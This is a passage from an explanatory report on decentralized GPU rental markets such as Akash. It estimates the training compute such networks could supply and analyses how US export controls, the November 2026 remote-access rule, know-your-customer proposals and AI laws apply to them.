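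Epoch AI thought bandwidth was unlikely to prevent GPUs connected over the internet from training a frontier model. INTELLECT-1 had used only DiLoCo and 8-bit updates to reduce communication. Stronger compression could in theory allow a model eight times larger. Since larger models also need more data, the training run would use about 64 times the compute. Streaming might add another factor of four. Developers had not yet tested all these methods together at scale, but Epoch AI saw enough options to be optimistic.

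It was less sure that decentralized projects could gather the chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them, so plenty of hardware existed elsewhere. To estimate how much of it a project could attract, Epoch AI looked at two precedents:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2×10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4 and other models of its generation.
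- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could build an AI site with about a gigawatt of power, enough for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP.

These precedents suggested that networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, which would sustain the current rate of growth for three to six years. Epoch AI still thought decentralized developers were unlikely to amass frontier amounts of compute this decade. It also expected frontier companies to avoid training over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres.

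The Bitcoin comparison is the more generous of the two. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI, so the figure shows only how much people will invest when a network pays them well. A training network would have to pay similarly well to attract as much investment, and owners of good AI chips can already earn money by renting them to ordinary customers.

Epoch AI's estimate of the Covenant network's throughput also looks too high. It was 9×10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about 8×10^16 FLOP/s, the equivalent of 200 H100s at 40% of peak. This lower figure is consistent with Epoch AI's own estimate that matching Folding@home would take a 30-fold expansion. At that rate, the network's throughput would be several thousand times less than a frontier data centre's.

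Decentralized training compute has also grown more slowly recently. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one large project could change it. But Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 use several thousand times as much as Covenant-72B did. This last figure is an extrapolation because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

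### What Akash's GPUs could train

Suppose Akash had the full 1,000 GPUs that its 2025 review advertised, all of them H100s running at 40% of their peak:

- Speed: 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^17 FLOP/s.
- Compute in 100 days: about 3.5×10^24 FLOP.
- Time to reach 10^26 FLOP: about eight years.

These assumptions all favour Akash, which had only 249 GPUs in June 2026, not all of them available or as fast as an H100. The calculation also ignores breakdowns and any efficiency lost because the machines are far apart. If the 1,000 GPUs were in 125 machines of eight, extending Epoch AI's rule implies that the 100-day run's effective compute would fall by a factor of about 2.6, to the equivalent of 1.4×10^24 FLOP in a data centre.

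To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a tenant would need about 29,000 H100s, over 100 times as many GPUs as Akash had in June. Better software can reduce the efficiency lost when GPUs are far apart, but it can't make up for this shortage.

A run like Covenant-72B is closer to Akash's scale. If all 249 GPUs on the network had been H100s, they could have done the same amount of computation in about two months. But the tenant would have had to rent the whole network and find machines large enough to hold the model. The tenant would also have gained little, because anyone can download a better open-weight model for free.

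### Why post-training and inference suit scattered GPUs better

A developer who starts from an open-weight model can skip pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The developer then needs to do only post-training, which now often relies on reinforcement learning.

The model's many attempts at each problem are easy to divide among machines. Each machine needs a copy of the model and a set of problems, and sends back mostly text. The machines don't need to contact each other, and generating attempts can take less memory than training. A slow GPU just contributes fewer attempts.

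Prime Intellect used volunteers' GPUs to help further train QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes how these GPUs generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems while a trusted central cluster updated the model. Each new version was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average to send out. The transfer caused little delay because the volunteers' machines kept working on a slightly older version in the meantime. These machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster.

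The gains were small. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, while the score on an instruction-following test fell by about two points. The researchers noted that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect went back to a centralized cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

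In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expected a very large future run to use much of its compute for generating attempts and synthetic training data rather than for pre-training. If so, scattered GPUs could do a larger share of the work, but a frontier project would still need enormous numbers of them.

Inference is easier still, because machines can handle separate requests without exchanging data. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 and is well suited to Akash. The largest open-weight models need several GPUs with fast links between them, so a tenant would usually rent a whole multi-GPU machine from one provider.

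## Whether export controls and cloud rules reach decentralized GPU markets

US export controls cover shipping most of the good hardware on Akash abroad, but until late 2026 they mostly didn't cover renting it out. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed that gap for customers from China and other embargoed countries, but it applies only to amounts of compute well above what Akash had in June. Broader proposals to make cloud companies identify their customers have moved slowly. Laws on AI models apply to the developer wherever the GPUs are.

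### Controls on the chips

Export controls apply to goods. A seller may need a licence to send a chip abroad, and a foreign owner may need one to send it on to a third country or hand it to someone else in the same country. Akash doesn't make or ship chips, so these rules affect it indirectly, by limiting which hardware can legally reach which countries.

The US government rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set the main cutoff at 4,800 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

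Both gaming cards that Homenode accepted at its launch are above that cutoff. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300 and the RTX 5090 about 6,700, and Nvidia told investors in October 2023 that the new rule covered the 4090. The rule was somewhat easier on gaming chips than on data-centre chips, with a notification requirement for a small number of high-end gaming chips, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. But these controls restrict where a seller can ship a card, and someone in Texas who buys a 5090 in a shop and rents it out through Homenode hasn't exported it.

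The controls also depend on who the buyer is. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if it operates elsewhere (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't freely buy H100s, but it could rent them.

Both the government and Nvidia have tried to limit such rentals through conditions on chip sales. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows some sales to China if, among other conditions, the buyer uses "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A buyer bound by that condition could hardly offer the chips to anyone with a crypto wallet. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported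 in November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Such conditions work best on large buyers who deal directly with Nvidia and want to keep doing so, and much less well on someone with a few second-hand cards.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls did not cover renting chips because of how BIS interpreted the word "export". According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer even if shipping them to that customer's country required a licence. Wiley concluded that the new interim final rule materially narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it.

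The new rule in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain customers a significant volume of compute. These are customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. The rule applies wherever the customer's staff are located and covers both direct and indirect access.

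"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 750 H100s or 2,300 RTX 4090s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). At 40% of peak performance, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The threshold leaves out small customers but is well below the size of a frontier cluster. BIS wrote that it was concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, so a large inference service would count too.

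The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

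Data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on each customer, including checking whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau owns or controls it, directly or indirectly. The customer's name is not enough to establish this, since a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shenzhen.

The rule has two main exemptions. The licence requirement for data centres doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops use to suggest products. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. In return, these companies must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

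BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was meant to stop customers from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) The case most often linked to the rule is that of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reported that Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

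US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China itself, which would be more serious than the rentals (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rentals may have been lawful at the time. Morrison Foerster called BIS's claims about the legal status of such past arrangements contestable.

Megaspeed was a conventional cloud company with large data centres and a few big customers. Its rental business did not need blockchain or low-communication training, and reported figures suggest it had far more hardware than Akash. A Chinese company that can rent a whole data centre from such a supplier has little reason to assemble a cluster from gaming cards. Blocking such rentals could make decentralized markets more attractive, though they would still need enough chips.

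### What the rule means for providers on Akash

If a small provider outside the United States has 16 H100s, their combined TPP is about 250,000, or 2% of the threshold, so renting all of them to a Chinese company would not by itself require a licence under the new data-centre rule. The whole of Akash would also have been below the threshold in June 2026. If all 249 of its GPUs had been H100s, their combined TPP would have been about 4 million, a third of the threshold.

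The answer is less clear if the network grows. A thousand H100s would exceed the threshold if one Chinese company rented them all and the rule treated the providers as a single supplier. BIS adds up compute across "linked" data centres, and digital links between sites are enough to count. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

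Decentralized-training software arguably fits this definition while a run lasts, since it divides the work among sites and keeps copies of the model synchronized. But independent owners on Akash share only a marketplace. If their machines are linked, the tenant does it, and the owners may never find out. The definition fits one company with several sites much better than it fits unrelated owners whose machines a customer combines.

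A provider would also have to know, in the legal sense, what it was supplying. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and allow the government to infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A provider who sees only a wallet address and a container may not know that the tenant has a Chinese parent company. But that is a weak defence if the provider was supposed to check, and the rule includes no guidance on how to do due diligence on a wallet. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still clarify both points.

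A provider inside the United States probably has more freedom. The licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the regulations use "in-country" to mean within a foreign country. An American who buys GPUs from an American shop and installs them at home or in a US data centre does none of these things. If BIS still holds that renting out computing capacity is not itself an export, the new rule doesn't seem to stop that person from renting to a Chinese company. Some doubt remains because BIS's explanation refers to "overseas" data centres in some places and to data centres "wherever located" in another.

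US sanctions still apply to that provider. They forbid Americans from supplying most services to Iran or Cuba, or to anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, and the Treasury can impose civil penalties even on someone who didn't know who the customer was. Sanctions have no compute threshold, and they give an American provider on Akash a more immediate reason than the November rule to care who the tenant is.

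The remote-access rule hardly matters to someone who rents out a single gaming card from home. An RTX 4090 has less than 0.05% of the threshold, so whether the home counts as a data centre makes no practical difference. Someone in Malaysia or Brazil may notice the shipping rule first, because sellers now have to work out whether high-end gaming cards need a licence to be shipped there.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. BIS can threaten to cut off a data-centre company's supply of chips, and it can threaten a country with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system. Neither threat would have much effect on someone who owns four GPUs and doesn't plan to buy more.

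### Who could check the customers

Unlike export controls, know-your-customer (KYC) rules would apply whether or not a chip crosses a border. The best-known proposal, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), borrows the idea from banking. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. The government would adjust the threshold over time to cover frontier developers and exempt most others.

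Egan and Heim argued that regulating cloud access would be more precise than controlling chip sales. A government can't easily recall a chip after a sale, but a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time. An Akash provider can also end a lease, but it sees only the compute a customer rents from it. Akash is also small enough at present that a threshold aimed at frontier developers would exempt all its users.

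In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders it was based on.

In its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told cloud companies to treat some requests for help with training as a warning sign concerning a new category of controlled model weights. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed that category and most of the rest of the rule.

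Congress is considering a bill from Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access, which could close the apparent gap for providers inside the United States. Unlike the November rule, such a law could apply even if nobody moves a chip. Tang reported that the House had passed the bill and that several related bills, including one on tracking AI chips, were before the Senate.

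A know-your-customer law would have to specify who on Akash must verify customers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal defined cloud infrastructure broadly enough to cover an Akash lease, but it placed the duty on whoever offers the service. That is plainly Amazon on Amazon's cloud, but on Akash it could be the provider who owns the machine, or Overclock Labs when a customer uses its Console website, or both.

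Overclock Labs is in the best position to check customers' identities. Console already bills customers' cards, and adding an identity check would be a familiar step for any online business. A card payment alone doesn't satisfy the November rule, because it doesn't show who ultimately owns the customer's company. AkashML, the inference service, could check its customers the same way, but when requests come through a middleman such as OpenRouter, only the middleman may know who sent them.

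Checks at Console would miss tenants who use their own wallets and deal with the network directly. Providers don't have to bid, so they could cover some of that gap by refusing tenants who haven't proved their identity, but they would lose business unless other providers did the same. Holders of AKT could in principle vote to build an identity requirement into the network's software, but that would end the permissionless access that is much of Akash's appeal.

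Akash already lets an auditor sign a provider's description of its hardware and location, and a tenant can choose to accept bids only from providers with that signature. The same method could work for tenants if a trusted company checked their identity and signed a statement about it, without publishing their names on the ledger.

The owner of an ordinary machine can usually inspect a tenant's container and see roughly what it is running. Confidential computing limits the owner to seeing how many GPUs the tenant has leased, for how long, and how much power and network traffic they use. That is enough to measure compute and may be enough to guess that the tenant is training a model, but it doesn't show what the model is for.

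Identity checks therefore matter more as confidential computing spreads, because a provider who can't look inside a job has to rely on knowing the customer. The technology could also help regulators, because the hardware can produce a signed record of the software it is running. A tenant could use that record to prove which software a job runs without exposing its data. This would take a rule requiring such proof and an agreed list of acceptable software.

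### Rules on models and clusters

Some AI laws apply to the developer, regardless of who supplies the compute. The EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to train a model. Above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

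Neither the EU's compute threshold nor California's depends on where the GPUs are or who owns them, so a developer who trained a model on a thousand scattered machines would have the same duties as one who trained it at a single site. The decentralized runs so far are well below both thresholds. Covenant-72B's training compute was a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

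Covenant-72B exceeds a lower EU threshold, however. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission used 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a language model is general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source models. When several parties build a model together, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the responsible developer. This approach suits today's company-run projects better than it would suit a true peer-to-peer one.

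Someone who uses Akash to fine-tune an existing model will rarely take on new duties in the EU. The guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and most fine-tuning takes far less.

The weakness of these laws is that regulators mostly learn a model's training compute from its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a second source by requiring the owners of very large computing clusters to report them. The order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, connected by links of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the precision common in training.

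Akash would have been far outside that definition, as would a company that split the same 100,000 chips among several sites. The order's separate threshold for models, 10^26 operations, would still have applied to the company's models, but the government would have lost a way to check the company's report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The November 2026 rule deals better with hardware spread across distant sites, because it counts linked sites together and sets no minimum connection speed. Its purpose is much narrower, though. It concerns customers from embargoed countries, so the government would not learn from it about an American or European developer training across many sites. Rahman's 2026 paper on distributed training concluded that such training could weaken rules that rely on spotting large clusters, and recommended measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower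 protections.
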